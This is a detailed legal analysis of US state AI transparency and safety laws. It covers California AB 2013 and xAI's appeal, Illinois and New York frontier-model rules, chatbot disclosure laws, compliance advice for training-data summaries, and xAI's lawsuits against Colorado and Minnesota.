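The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law's framework and transparency rules. The auditor's report must cover any material deviations, the reasons for them and the quality of the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy on its website within 30 days of receiving the report.

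The duty to publish the audit report is probably the clause most vulnerable to legal challenge in any of the three laws, because it makes the developer publish someone else's opinion, possibly a harsh one, whereas a framework contains the developer's own account of its work. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, struck down a rule that made companies describe some of their products as not found to be "conflict free", meaning free of minerals that finance armed groups in central Africa. The court objected to making companies condemn themselves in terms the government had chosen.

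Illinois can answer that the government doesn't choose the auditor's words, and that the developer can publish a reply. Public companies have included auditors' opinions in their annual reports for decades, but those opinions help investors decide whether to buy shares. Illinois would need to show that its audits similarly help AI customers, such as a bank that wants assurance before it builds a service on a model.

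The audit requirement is much safer from legal challenge than the publication requirement. Inspection and audit requirements mainly regulate conduct, and the developer can impose reasonable security measures on the auditor's access to unredacted material. Under SB 315's severability provisions, courts are to keep the rest of the law if they strike down part of it. Illinois could have the auditor report to the state, and state officials could then publish their own conclusions.

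### AI-content labels

State AI laws cover more than frontier models. California alone enacted more than a dozen AI laws in 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). An earlier California law, SB 942, is about recognising AI-generated images, video and audio. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed its start from 1 January to 2 August 2026.

SB 942 applies to generative AI providers with more than a million monthly users. They must offer a free tool that checks whether their system made a piece of content, and they must let users add a visible label. They must also embed a hidden label with the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, as far as is technically feasible and reasonable.

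The hidden label required by California's SB 942 contains only factual information and hardly interferes with anyone's message. But it attaches to content that may be fully protected speech, such as a political cartoon or a short film. A challenger could cite *Riley*, in which the Supreme Court refused to separate a required statement from the fundraiser's appeal that surrounded it. California's answer is that the user decides whether to add the visible label, so the only compulsory one is in the file's data, where an ordinary viewer won't see it. The hidden label is the part of SB 942 most vulnerable to a legal challenge, but the risk is still fairly low.

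### Laws that require a chatbot to say it is AI

Several states require some chatbots to tell people that they aren't human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires this of companion chatbots if a reasonable person might otherwise believe they were talking to a human. Since November 2025, New York has required AI companions to remind users during long conversations that they aren't talking to a human. Maine has a disclosure rule for chatbots used in trade, and Utah has one for some consumer services.

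These notices would probably survive even if the court accepted xAI's arguments. They are short, true and about the product the person is using. Many also apply only when people might be misled, so they fit xAI's narrow reading of *Zauderer* as a rule about preventing deception. A company would have a stronger case if a state required the notice even when nobody could be confused, or required it so often that it disrupted the conversation.

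Other clauses of SB 243 are more open to challenge than the notice. One makes operators tell users that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors", which is a judgement about the product in California's words. California would compare it to an accepted health warning, and the success of that argument would depend on the evidence of harm. Operators must also publish details of how they prevent their chatbots from producing suicidal content. This requirement is a smaller version of SB 53's framework, but much closer to what a parent would want to know before letting a child use the product.

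### Other training-data proposals

Legislators elsewhere have tried to copy AB 2013. Washington's HB 1168 and New York's A6578, both introduced in 2025, proposed public documentation of training data. A published ruling on AB 2013 would apply almost directly to such a law in Washington, which is in the Ninth Circuit, but not to one in New York.

California's AB 412, also from 2025, proposed requiring developers to document copyrighted works in their training data and answer questions from copyright owners. An illustrator would get a better answer under AB 412 than under AB 2013, but the bill would be harder to defend. Developers would have to investigate who owns a great many works, which resembles the Scope 3 problem of reporting on third parties. The consumer-choice argument would also be weaker, because the information would go to people who may want to sue the developer rather than buy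 its product.

### How much damage could a broad ruling do?

The warnings about xAI's appeal are easiest to justify if the judges accept its free-speech theory in full. If they decided that a general summary of training data isn't commercial speech because it doesn't propose a sale, a safety framework or an audit report would have almost no chance of qualifying. Sokhansanj expects that xAI's arguments, if successful, would cast doubt on SB 53 and the RAISE Act, as well as environmental and health disclosures. Ben Rashkovich, whose organisation filed a brief for California, told Transformer that one could plausibly conclude that xAI "doesn't want government disclosure requirements for AI, period".

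The Open Markets Institute (2026), which joined another brief supporting California, fears that governing AI would become much harder if companies could use the First Amendment to withhold basic facts about their products. Many proposals for regulating AI begin with disclosure because it restricts companies less than bans or licences do. Without that option, states might give up on regulating AI or turn to rules that developers would like even less.

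The effect may well be smaller, because California may win, or lose only on takings or vagueness, which would matter less to these laws. Even a loss on speech could leave much of a law standing, as *Sanchez* shows. The court there found parts of California's climate programme likely unconstitutional, but companies' first Scope 1 and 2 reports were still due the next day, 10 November, according to WilmerHale.

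Writing in January, Sokhansanj added that the Supreme Court had recently declined to reconsider the law on compelled disclosures in a dispute over graphic cigarette warnings, leaving in place a lower-court decision that rejected tighter limits on *Zauderer*. That is a less reassuring sign now, because the Court has since shown interest in the Oregon drug-pricing case.

A Ninth Circuit ruling also wouldn't bind federal judges in New York, which is in the Second Circuit, or Illinois, which is in the Seventh. Illinois's law may still be vulnerable, because the Seventh Circuit has its own precedents against compelled opinions. In *Entertainment Software Association v. Blagojevich* (2006), it blocked an Illinois law that made shops put an "18" sticker on sexually explicit video games. The court thought the sticker conveyed a subjective and highly controversial message.

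The overlap between the three laws also protects the public's access to information. Davis Wright Tremaine calls them a de facto national standard because the largest developers operate in all three states. Californians can also read a framework that a developer publishes for New York. From January 2027, a challenger that defeated only SB 53 would therefore gain little, unless California required something that New York didn't. To keep its framework private, a developer would also need to defeat New York's law and, from 2028, Illinois's.

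On the other hand, a win for California in xAI's case wouldn't necessarily protect the frontier-model laws. If the judges uphold AB 2013 because it calls for plain facts that help customers choose a product, that reasoning will do little to support a clause that calls for judgements about disasters. A challenger could even quote the opinion against SB 53. The published frameworks are already vulnerable because of *X Corp.* and *Sanchez*, which bind courts in California however xAI's appeal turns out. The appeal matters most for factual disclosure requirements, which are fairly secure under those two cases but would lose that security if xAI won a broad ruling.

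### The most exposed clause in each law

The ratings assume that *Sanchez* and *Stolfi* remain good law in the Ninth Circuit and that courts elsewhere find them persuasive.

| Law | Starting date | Most exposed clause | Reason | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Published safety framework | Public judgements about uncertain future risks, much like SB 261 | High |
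| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Published framework "in detail" | The same problem as SB 53, with less room for general answers | High, but outside the circuit |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 | Published audit report | The developer must publish another party's opinion of its conduct | High, but outside the circuit |
| California SB 942 | 2 August 2026 | Hidden label in AI-generated content | Factual, but attached to content that may be fully protected speech | Fairly low |
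| California SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | A judgement about the product in the state's words | Moderate |
| New York's AI companion law | 5 November 2025 | Repeated reminders that the companion isn't human | Factual and brief, but users may already know | Low |
| Maine and Utah chatbot rules | Already in force | Notice that the user is dealing with AI | Factual, about the product and aimed at preventing confusion | Low |
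| Washington HB 1168 and New York A6578 | Proposals from 2025 | Descriptions of data sources | Depends on the detail required and on any protection for trade secrets | Similar to AB 2013 |
| California AB 412 | Proposal from 2025 | Records of copyrighted works | Requires research into third parties and mainly serves people who aren't customers | Moderate to high |

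## Complying while the appeal is pending

AB 2013 still applies to xAI and every other developer it covers, because no court has suspended it. A developer that offers a covered system and has no summary on its website is already late.

It is less clear how much a summary has to contain. Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) found no official guidance on this in January and predicted that many developers would copy the largest companies' first disclosures. Those disclosures are quite general, and there is no known ruling on whether they are enough.

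### Deciding whether a system is covered

The law applies to generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or other content resembling its training data. A spam filter that only sorts messages is not covered. For a generative system, a company has to work out whether it designed, built or substantially modified the system, whether members of the public in California can use it, and whether it was released in 2022 or later. A company can be covered even if it has no office in California. Weil's *AI Transparency Data Disclosures* (2025) includes a questionnaire for this step and a template for the summary.

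Fine-tuning someone else's model counts if it materially changes what the model does or how well it performs. A firm could argue that a small adjustment made no material difference, but firms usually fine-tune a model to improve its performance. The sensible precaution is to run the same tests before and after fine-tuning and keep the results.

A developer that posts a model's weights for anyone to download is also covered, even if it charges nothing. Someone who only hosts a copy has a better argument for not being covered, since they neither built nor changed the model.

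Products built on another company's model are the hardest to classify. A travel agency that writes instructions for a commercial chatbot and puts the chatbot on its website hasn't trained anything, but it has arguably designed a "service". Judge Bernal thought it unclear whether the law covers systems that a company licenses or builds into its own. Until that question is settled, the agency could post a short page that names the underlying model, links to the developer's summary and describes any data the agency added.

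### Gathering the records

Next, the developer needs to compile an internal inventory of datasets. For each one, it needs to record the supplier or source website, any licence, the approximate size, the kinds of data and labels, the collection dates, the date of first use, any cleaning, and the systems that used it. The inventory can be far more detailed than the published summary, and the developer should keep it confidential.

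Test data belongs in the inventory as well. Section 3110 defines training to include testing, validation and fine-tuning by the developer, so a set of questions used only to check the finished model may count as training data.

Old models are the hardest part of complying. A developer short of time should start with its current systems, then cover older ones that are still available. The statute is less clear about models that developers withdrew before 2026.

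Some records will be missing. If nobody wrote down when the company collected a dataset in 2023, the company can check its contracts, emails and download logs, note where it looked, and publish an estimate labelled as such. The law has no express exception for poor records, but an honest estimate is much easier to defend than an omission or an invented date.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have published

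OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in fewer than 300 words. Anthropic's disclosure is longer and goes through the topics one by one. Tyler Johnston quotes and criticises much of it in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* The comparison below draws on OpenAI's page and, for Anthropic, on Johnston's and Goodwin's accounts. Tokens are the small pieces of text or other data that a model processes.

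| Topic | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sources | Public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, synthetic data | Web content from its crawler, data from third parties, data from users who opted in, data it generated itself |
| 3. Number of data points | Trillions of tokens | Billions of tokens |
| 4. Types | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content | Text, images, human preferences, safety and adversarial data |
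| 5. Intellectual property | Some data "may be" under copyright; some is in the public domain | Much the same, with a reference to standard industry practice |
| 6. Bought or licensed | Mentions partners but not the terms | Mentions commercial arrangements |
| 7. Personal information | May be present; the company tries to reduce it | Incidentally present in web data |
| 8. Aggregate consumer information | May be present | May be present if the web content or acquired data contain it |
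| 9. Cleaning | Yes, to improve performance and accuracy | Yes, including tools that obscure sensitive data |
| 10. Collection period | About 2018 to the present | Refers readers to each model's documentation |
| 11. First use | 2021 | No date |
| 12. Synthetic data | Yes | Yes |

Neither company names a dataset. OpenAI addresses the second topic, how the data serve the system's purpose, by saying that the data help its systems understand language and the world, and so support creativity, research and people's daily lives.

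OpenAI at least gives dates, though 2021 is a puzzling answer because the company released GPT-3 in 2020. It may refer only to the data behind systems that the law covers. OpenAI also gives one answer for every system, so a company choosing between two of its models can't tell from the page whether their training data differ.

Johnston criticizes Anthropic most strongly for answers that are missing or misleading, rather than just general. He thinks "billions" understates the amount of data by a factor of 10,000 to a million, given that Meta trained a 2024 model on 15 trillion tokens. The disclosure refers readers to each model's documentation for collection dates, but he couldn't find the dates in the document for Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's newest public model. He also doubts that the listed sources cover the printed books that Anthropic bought and scanned.

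His claim that an AI wrote the disclosure matters less. He relied on Pangram, a detection tool that classified the text as entirely AI-generated, and treated the tool's error rate of one in 10,000 as a 99.99% chance that it was right about this document. The error rate alone can't establish that. AB 2013 also requires only that a summary's contents be adequate, regardless of who drafts it. The PDF's title did contain the word "[DRAFT]", which suggests that the document needed another review.

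Johnston didn't score the companies, but he thought Anthropic's disclosure might be the best of the group and that OpenAI's and xAI's had many of the same faults.

xAI's disclosure is harder to find. Its motion cites the safety framework that xAI (2025) dated 30 December and wrote to comply with SB 53, California's frontier-model law. A customer curious about training data would have little reason to open a document about weapons and loss of control. According to Popular AI, the disclosure describes the sources in broad groups, much as OpenAI's does.

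### What the European summaries add

Google and Meta are harder to compare. In a January review, Goodwin discussed only OpenAI and Anthropic and said it remained to be seen how other major developers would comply with the California law. The EU's AI Act, however, requires providers of general-purpose models to describe their training data on a standard template, and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the Gemini 3 Pro family.

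xAI has published one too. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) puts the model's text data in the band above 10 trillion tokens, names the company's web crawler, and says that the third-party data include text, images, audio or video. In SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5 update for Grok 4.6*, the company added that some of this material was licensed visual content, work obtained from creators, and datasets built for AI training.

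These summaries complicate xAI's argument in California that the sources and sizes of its datasets are trade secrets, because anything xAI has published in them is no longer secret. But a range with no upper limit reveals very little about size, and xAI could say it fears a demand for precise figures. California could answer that AB 2013 also allows ranges.

Developers can reuse much of a European summary for California, especially if it covers a single model. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers only that model and its later releases. But a European summary may not include everything California requires, such as when the developer first used a dataset.

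The template makes companies easier to compare but doesn't make their answers reliable. The blogger Maynard, who compared 11 such summaries, cautioned that companies had supplied every figure themselves, without an audit. Three of the 11 covered variants of one Microsoft model, so the collection isn't a survey of the market. He also points out that a developer may have used a type of source that its summary leaves out.

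### Choosing how much detail to give

The statute requires a high-level summary, so broad categories of sources are a reasonable starting point. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill's purpose as helping people make informed decisions, and a developer can check a draft against that purpose. A buyer learns almost nothing from "data from the internet." From "public web pages, mainly in English, collected up to March 2026," a buyer can infer that the model may be weak in other languages and may lack information about later events, and rivals still don't get a list of websites.

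A developer should answer yes or no on topics that begin with "whether." If it knows that its data include copyrighted works, it should say so instead of writing that they "may." Writing "may" is fair only if the developer has looked and still can't tell. On synthetic data, the law requires only a yes or no, and any explanation is optional, according to the text in AGORA.

A disclosure needs a sentence explaining the purpose of the data. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) is clearly laid out, with a numbered heading for each topic, but its answer on purpose describes the company's mission of combining emotional and raw intelligence. An explanation of what the datasets teach the model to do would have been more useful. QuillBot's *AI Models and Training Data* presents the topics as plain questions, such as how much data the company uses, which may suit customers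 better than statutory wording.

Even when the full answer on a topic is a trade secret, a developer shouldn't leave the topic blank. AB 2013 has no redaction clause, so an empty heading is an obvious target for enforcement. The developer can usually give a more general answer, such as a range for the size of a dataset, or "a commercial provider of medical text" if its contract forbids naming the supplier.

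Developers can treat data cleaning the same way. xAI says its cleaning methods are secret, yet it publicly describes in its motion how AI engineers remove duplicate and incomplete entries and convert data into tokens. A sentence describing those steps would cover the topic without revealing a distinctive technique.

If even a general answer would expose something valuable, the developer should write a confidential memo that identifies the secret, the topic that would reveal it and the likely damage. Judge Bernal found that xAI hadn't shown its takings claim was likely to succeed, because the company hadn't supplied this kind of detail. A memo written at the time would also be better evidence than an explanation lawyers write after an enforcement letter arrives.

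### Publishing and updating

The developer must post the summary on its own website before Californians can use the system. The statute doesn't prescribe a format or a location on the site, but a page with "training data" in its title is easier to defend than a passage inside another policy. The page should name the systems it covers and carry a fixed date. OpenAI's page has shown only how many days ago the company updated it, so readers can't easily tell whether an update came before a particular release. The developer should save a copy of every version.

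A developer must post its documentation before launching a new release or substantial modification, so the task belongs on the release checklist. Fixing a broken button wouldn't trigger the duty, but retraining a model to handle a new language almost certainly would. Small updates can add up to a material change, so a developer that ships one every week might also review its posted documentation every few months.

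### Who can enforce the law

Since AB 2013 has no penalty clause, enforcement will probably come through California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The word "unlawful" lets a plaintiff rely on a breach of almost any other law, even one without its own penalty. Orrick's *State Attorneys General on Applying Existing State Laws to AI* (2025) notes that California's attorney general has issued guidance on how the Unfair Competition Law applies to AI.

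The attorney general can sue, as can district attorneys, the city attorneys of the largest cities and some other local government lawyers. They can seek an injunction and civil penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation.

Private plaintiffs can sue only if they lost money or property because of the practice, and they can obtain restitution or an injunction but not damages or civil penalties. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court let customers sue over locks wrongly labelled "Made in U.S.A.", because they said they wouldn't have bought the locks otherwise. A subscriber who chose a model because the developer falsely stated in its summary that it hadn't used personal information could make a similar argument. An illustrator who never paid for the model would find that argument harder to make, even if her drawings were in the training data.

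AB 2013 doesn't define a violation, so the $2,500 limit per violation leaves the maximum total penalty uncertain. A developer with four models and no summaries would face at most $10,000 if a judge counted each model as a violation. If the judge instead counted each of 100,000 Californian users, the maximum would be $250 million. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), which involved the same $2,500 limit, an appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after the trial judge had counted the communications individually.

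A penalty near the maximum seems unlikely for a developer that has posted a general summary in good faith. Judges must consider how serious, persistent and wilful the conduct was, as well as the defendant's assets. A false summary would be riskier than a vague one, because the state could call it fraudulent as well as unlawful.

The Unfair Competition Law also doesn't reach everyone AB 2013 covers. AB 2013 applies to state and local agencies, but California courts have generally held that public bodies can't be sued under the Unfair Competition Law. A volunteer who releases a free model might argue that the release isn't a business practice.

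California has prepared to enforce AB 2013 without saying what disclosures it will accept. Popular AI reports that the state's Department of Justice requested money to monitor compliance and bring cases. Sokhansanj wrote in January that enforcement had not begun. The state later declined to rule out action against xAI, according to PPC Land.

### Penalties for conduct during the appeal

The appeal doesn't prevent California from seeking penalties later for what developers do now. Plaintiffs generally have four years to sue under the Unfair Competition Law, so a failure to post a summary in January 2026 could lead to a case as late as January 2030. AB 2013 doesn't require the state to warn developers first or give them time to fix a poor summary.

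xAI would have a defence if it eventually won its lawsuit, because a state can't punish a company for exercising a constitutional right. Other developers could raise the same defence, but they would have to show that the reasoning also covered them.

It is harder to say whether xAI could face penalties if it wins an injunction, takes down its summary and then loses at trial. In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), a dispute over an Illinois law on company takeovers, Justice Stevens thought a temporary injunction didn't protect a company from later penalties if the law turned out to be valid, while Justice Marshall thought it should. The Court didn't resolve the disagreement.

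xAI could also cite *Oklahoma Operating Co. v. Love* (1920). The Supreme Court said there that a laundry with reasonable grounds for challenging the state's price controls should not have to pay the penalties that built up during its lawsuit. But the laundry had no other safe way to get the controls reviewed, whereas xAI could sue before anyone tried to enforce AB 2013 against it. For a developer that simply waits for xAI to win, the case offers even less protection.

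### When a summary becomes evidence in a copyright lawsuit

Many companies that must publish training-data summaries are also defending copyright claims. Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split* reports that a group of writers must sue Anthropic, Apple, Google, Perplexity AI, Nvidia and xAI separately. A company's own statements are generally admissible against it, so plaintiffs in such a case could cite anything in its AB 2013 summary.

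Admitting that the data include copyrighted works does the developer limited harm by itself, and such an admission is expected for a model trained on much of the web. An author still has to show that the developer copied a particular work, and the developer can still argue that training was fair use, which copyright law permits without the owner's consent.

Information about where the works came from is more sensitive. In the authors' case against Anthropic, a federal judge ruled in 2025 that training on books could be fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. Johnston complains that Anthropic's California disclosure doesn't mention the pirated collections. A disclosure that named a pirate library would help an author show in court how the developer obtained her book, while a general reference to third-party data would give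 her little to use.

That gives developers a reason to stay vague that is unrelated to competitors. xAI says it is concerned that rivals will copy its methods, but authors who are suing it would be interested in the same details.

A vague summary is also risky, because evidence in a lawsuit can contradict it. According to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*, Meta disclosed in a copyright suit that it had used nine magazine issues from a 17-year period to train its AI, and the judge called the idea that it had used only nine "rather fanciful". The disclosure wasn't made under AB 2013, but a public summary that described magazines as a major source would have made it even less believable. Developers should therefore check their summaries against what they have told courts and regulators. A developer that expects to be sued must also preserve its dataset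 records.

### A small firm that fine-tunes an open model

Suppose a five-person firm downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it to answer questions about renting a home in California. It uses 42,000 question-and-answer pairs: 30,000 licensed from a legal publisher, 9,000 written by paid contractors and 3,000 generated by a larger AI model. It tests the result on another 1,500 questions from the contractors. The original model answers 58% of them correctly, and the fine-tuned one answers 81%. The firm plans to offer the fine-tuned model to the public as a free chatbot from 1 March 2027.

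AB 2013 covers the firm. The improvement is material, Californians can use the chatbot, and neither the firm's size nor the lack of a price matters. It could publish the following answers before the launch:

| Topic | Draft answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners | A commercial legal publisher, contractors we paid, and another AI model |
| 2. Purpose | The examples teach the model the terms, deadlines and procedures of California tenancy law |
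| 3. Number of data points | 40,000–50,000 question-and-answer pairs for fine-tuning; 1,000–2,000 questions for testing |
| 4. Types | English text; we labelled test answers "correct" or "incorrect" |
| 5. Intellectual property | Yes, the publisher's material is under copyright |
| 6. Bought or licensed | Yes, we licensed the publisher's material and paid for the contractors' work |
| 7. Personal information | Yes, we removed most names and addresses, but some remain |
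| 8. Aggregate consumer information | No |
| 9. Cleaning | Yes, we removed duplicates, outdated rules and most personal details, to improve accuracy and privacy |
| 10. Collection period | January to October 2026; collection has ended |
| 11. First use | November 2026 |
| 12. Synthetic data | Yes, for some of the fine-tuning examples |

The answers take up less than a page and would help a tenant. A tenant who sees that data collection ended in October 2026 knows not to rely on the chatbot for a rent law that took effect the following January. The firm hasn't named its publisher or revealed which examples improved the model most.

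The firm still has to decide what to disclose about the original model, whose training data it has never seen. On a narrow reading, it need only describe its own fine-tuning and testing, because the statute defines training as work "by the developer". But the summary must cover datasets used in the system's "development", which could include all the data used to train the original model.

The safest response is a separate section that names the original model and version, links to its developer's summary, and attributes the information to that developer. If no summary exists, the firm can ask for one in writing, report what the model's public documentation contains, and say which topics it can't address instead of guessing. A prosecutor could still object, but the firm would have disclosed everything it knew.

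If the firm later retrains the chatbot on the 2027 rules, it has to update the summary before releasing the new version. It doesn't have to update it for a change to the website's colour.

### What to do on the day of a ruling

Developers should leave their summaries online on the day the Ninth Circuit rules, whoever wins. They should save the opinion, check which developers and topics the order covers, and keep the dataset inventory up to date. The ruling won't cancel a developer's duties under European law or SB 53.

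If California wins, a developer without a summary should post one immediately, because the state will have less reason to hold back. A developer that already has one should check whether the opinion says how much detail the law requires. The judges might, for example, uphold the law because it requires only general descriptions. The developer could then quote that passage if an official later demanded a list of websites. It should also watch for guidance from the attorney general and compare its summary with any example he approves.

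If xAI wins, other developers should assume they still have to comply unless the order expressly protects them. They can ask a lawyer whether the reasoning fits their own case and whether a separate lawsuit is worth the cost. In the meantime, they should go ahead with planned releases and include updated summaries. If the court blocks enforcement for only some of the twelve topics, developers not covered by the order should keep addressing all of them.

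xAI itself should wait until an injunction is actually in effect before removing anything. Even then, it would do well to keep an up-to-date summary ready to publish, because a later ruling could restore the duty and *Edgar* leaves open whether California could seek penalties for the gap.

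## Other lawsuits against state AI rules

Companies have challenged several state AI rules in court, including AB 2013. xAI has sued California over its training data law, Colorado over its law on discrimination by AI systems, and Minnesota over its law on fake nude images. X Corp., which belongs to the same group, has sued over laws on election deepfakes and social media reports. Other challengers include a satirical website and NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies.

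Most of these plaintiffs argue that a state law violates the Constitution. The Trump administration has backed xAI in two of the cases, and it also wants Congress to override many state AI laws. Congress could override AB 2013 even if California wins every free-speech argument in the Ninth Circuit.

### xAI's suit against Colorado

Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, was the first broad state law on "high-risk" AI, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* It covered systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or a home. It required developers and the businesses that used their systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", which included unlawful differences in results. A hiring tool that never considered race could therefore still be discriminatory under the act if it rejected far more applicants of one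 race than of another. The governor signed the act in May 2024, and legislators later postponed its start to 30 June 2026.

xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on 9 April 2026. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* groups the company's claims into four theories:

- The act violated the First Amendment by compelling speech, discriminating by content and viewpoint, and burdening users' speech.
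- It violated the Commerce Clause by regulating companies outside Colorado and burdening trade between states.
- Its key provisions were too vague.
- It violated the Equal Protection Clause, which limits a state's power to treat people differently by race or sex.

xAI's speech claim in Colorado goes further than its claim against California's AB 2013, which concerns describing training data rather than changing it. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports that the company called developing a model an "expressive act" and said it would have to alter both its training data and its system prompts, the standing instructions that shape a model's answers. Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026) quotes xAI's warning in the complaint that developers would have to "embed the state's preferred views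 into the very fabric of AI systems".

xAI has a helpful precedent in *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), also from Colorado, in which the Supreme Court held that the state couldn't use its anti-discrimination law to make a web designer create wedding websites that expressed a message she opposed. But in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR*, the case about military recruiters, the Court said that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring regulates conduct, even though it makes employers take down "White Applicants Only" signs. A score that ranks job applicants seems closer to a hiring decision than to a wedding website.

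xAI would also have to show that a model's output is its developer's speech, which courts haven't settled. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage, that a chatbot's output was speech. The case concerned a teenager who had killed himself after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot.

The Commerce Clause claim looks weaker. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the farms were in other states. xAI therefore couldn't win just by showing that it builds Grok outside Colorado.

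The Colorado act exempted uses of AI that increased diversity or redressed historical discrimination, so the challengers could argue on equal protection grounds that the state banned some differences in treatment and permitted others it liked. AB 2013 has no such exemption, and xAI makes no equal protection claim in California.

### The Justice Department joins the Colorado case

On 24 April 2026 the Justice Department asked to intervene as a party with its own complaint. The court agreed, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026) reports that the federal government had never before joined a lawsuit to contest a state AI law.

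The department made only an equal protection argument. As Gibson (2026) summarises it in *xAI v. Weiser*, a system's results will inevitably differ between groups, so companies that fear liability will adjust their systems until the differences disappear, which in practice means calibrating by race or sex to comply with the law.

Colorado had a reasonable answer, because the act required reasonable care rather than equal results. A company that found a gap in results could look for a faulty measure, such as a test that had little to do with the job, and fix it. But a cautious company might find it cheaper to adjust the results to close the gap, and the act's exemption for diversity made it harder for the state to say it opposed this.

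### How Colorado replaced the act before a court ruled

No judge ruled on these arguments. Three days after the department's filing, a magistrate judge approved a joint request from xAI, the department and Weiser to pause enforcement. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) explains that the state can't investigate or penalise violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, which xAI hadn't yet filed.

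Colorado's legislature then repealed the act and replaced it with SB 26-189. The House passed the new bill 57–6 and the Senate 34–1, according to LawFuel, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

According to Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* (2026), the new law drops the duty of reasonable care and no longer requires risk-management programmes or impact assessments. It applies when automated technology materially influences an important decision about someone. A business must say that it is using such a system and, if the decision goes against the person, explain within 30 days what role the system played. People can correct inaccurate data and ask for human review where that is commercially reasonable. Developers must give their business customers documentation on a system's intended uses, limitations and known risks.

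Industry had criticised the act for two years and legislators had already postponed it, so the repeal shouldn't be credited to xAI alone. But the lawsuit and the approaching deadline gave legislators less time to hold out for a stronger law.

EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* suggests that the repeal may make some or all of xAI's claims moot, leaving no live dispute for a court to decide. The remaining requirements are mostly about disclosure, so a challenge to SB 26-189 would look more like the AB 2013 case than the original Colorado suit did. Colorado might find the developer documentation easier to defend than California's public summaries, because developers give it to customers who are using the product. But describing "known risks" takes more judgement than reporting a dataset's size. The Ninth Circuit's ruling on AB 2013 wouldn't bind a judge in Colorado, which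 is in the Tenth Circuit.

### Where the Colorado suit stands

The suit was still ongoing in late October 2026, according to Addicting Info. McDermott says in *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* that it expects xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the new law too.

Published accounts disagree about xAI's next deadline. HR Dive (2026) says the company had 28 days after Colorado adopted either new rules or new legislation to seek an injunction or amend its complaint, which would have put the deadline in June. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) counts the 28 days from the attorney general's rulemaking and says the pause also covers SB 26-189. If that is correct, the new law could take effect on 1 January before the state can enforce it.

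Colorado's rules were still in draft on 26 October, when the attorney general's office held a public hearing. The office had promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that such a promise doesn't bind later enforcement decisions. The statute does require the attorney general, for the first three years, to give businesses 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, a grace period that AB 2013 lacks.

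### Minnesota's ban on fake nude images

xAI's third suit concerns a ban on "nudification", the use of AI to make realistic images that show a real person's intimate body parts when the original photo didn't. A Minnesota law that took effect on 1 August 2026 forbids companies to let users do this. The state can seek up to $500,000 for each violation, and victims can sue for damages.

xAI argues Minnesota's ban is overbroad and restricts speech based on its content. It says its image generator, Grok Imagine, already has "rigorous protections" against such pictures. Minnesota replies it acted against a flood of child sexual abuse material from products like Grok Imagine.

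xAI's objection has support from people who have little sympathy for the company. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) calls dislike of both Elon Musk and "nudify" apps reasonable but still sees real problems in the law's breadth. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, focuses on strict liability, which makes a company responsible even if it didn't know or intend that a user would make such an image. The Supreme Court rejected strict liability for booksellers in *Smith v. California* (1959), reasoning that a shopkeeper who is liable for any obscene book will stock only what he has read. An AI company that can't predict every prompt could make a similar argument. But it designs the tool and can build filters into it, which gives it more control than a bookseller has over an author.

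AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a docket summary, shows how quickly the case moved:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 27 July | xAI sues |
| 29 July | It asks for emergency relief |
| 31 July | Judge Donovan Frank refuses a temporary order |
| 19 August | He hears argument on a preliminary injunction |
| 4 September | He refuses that too, and xAI appeals the same day |
| 2 October | The Eighth Circuit grants xAI an injunction during the appeal |

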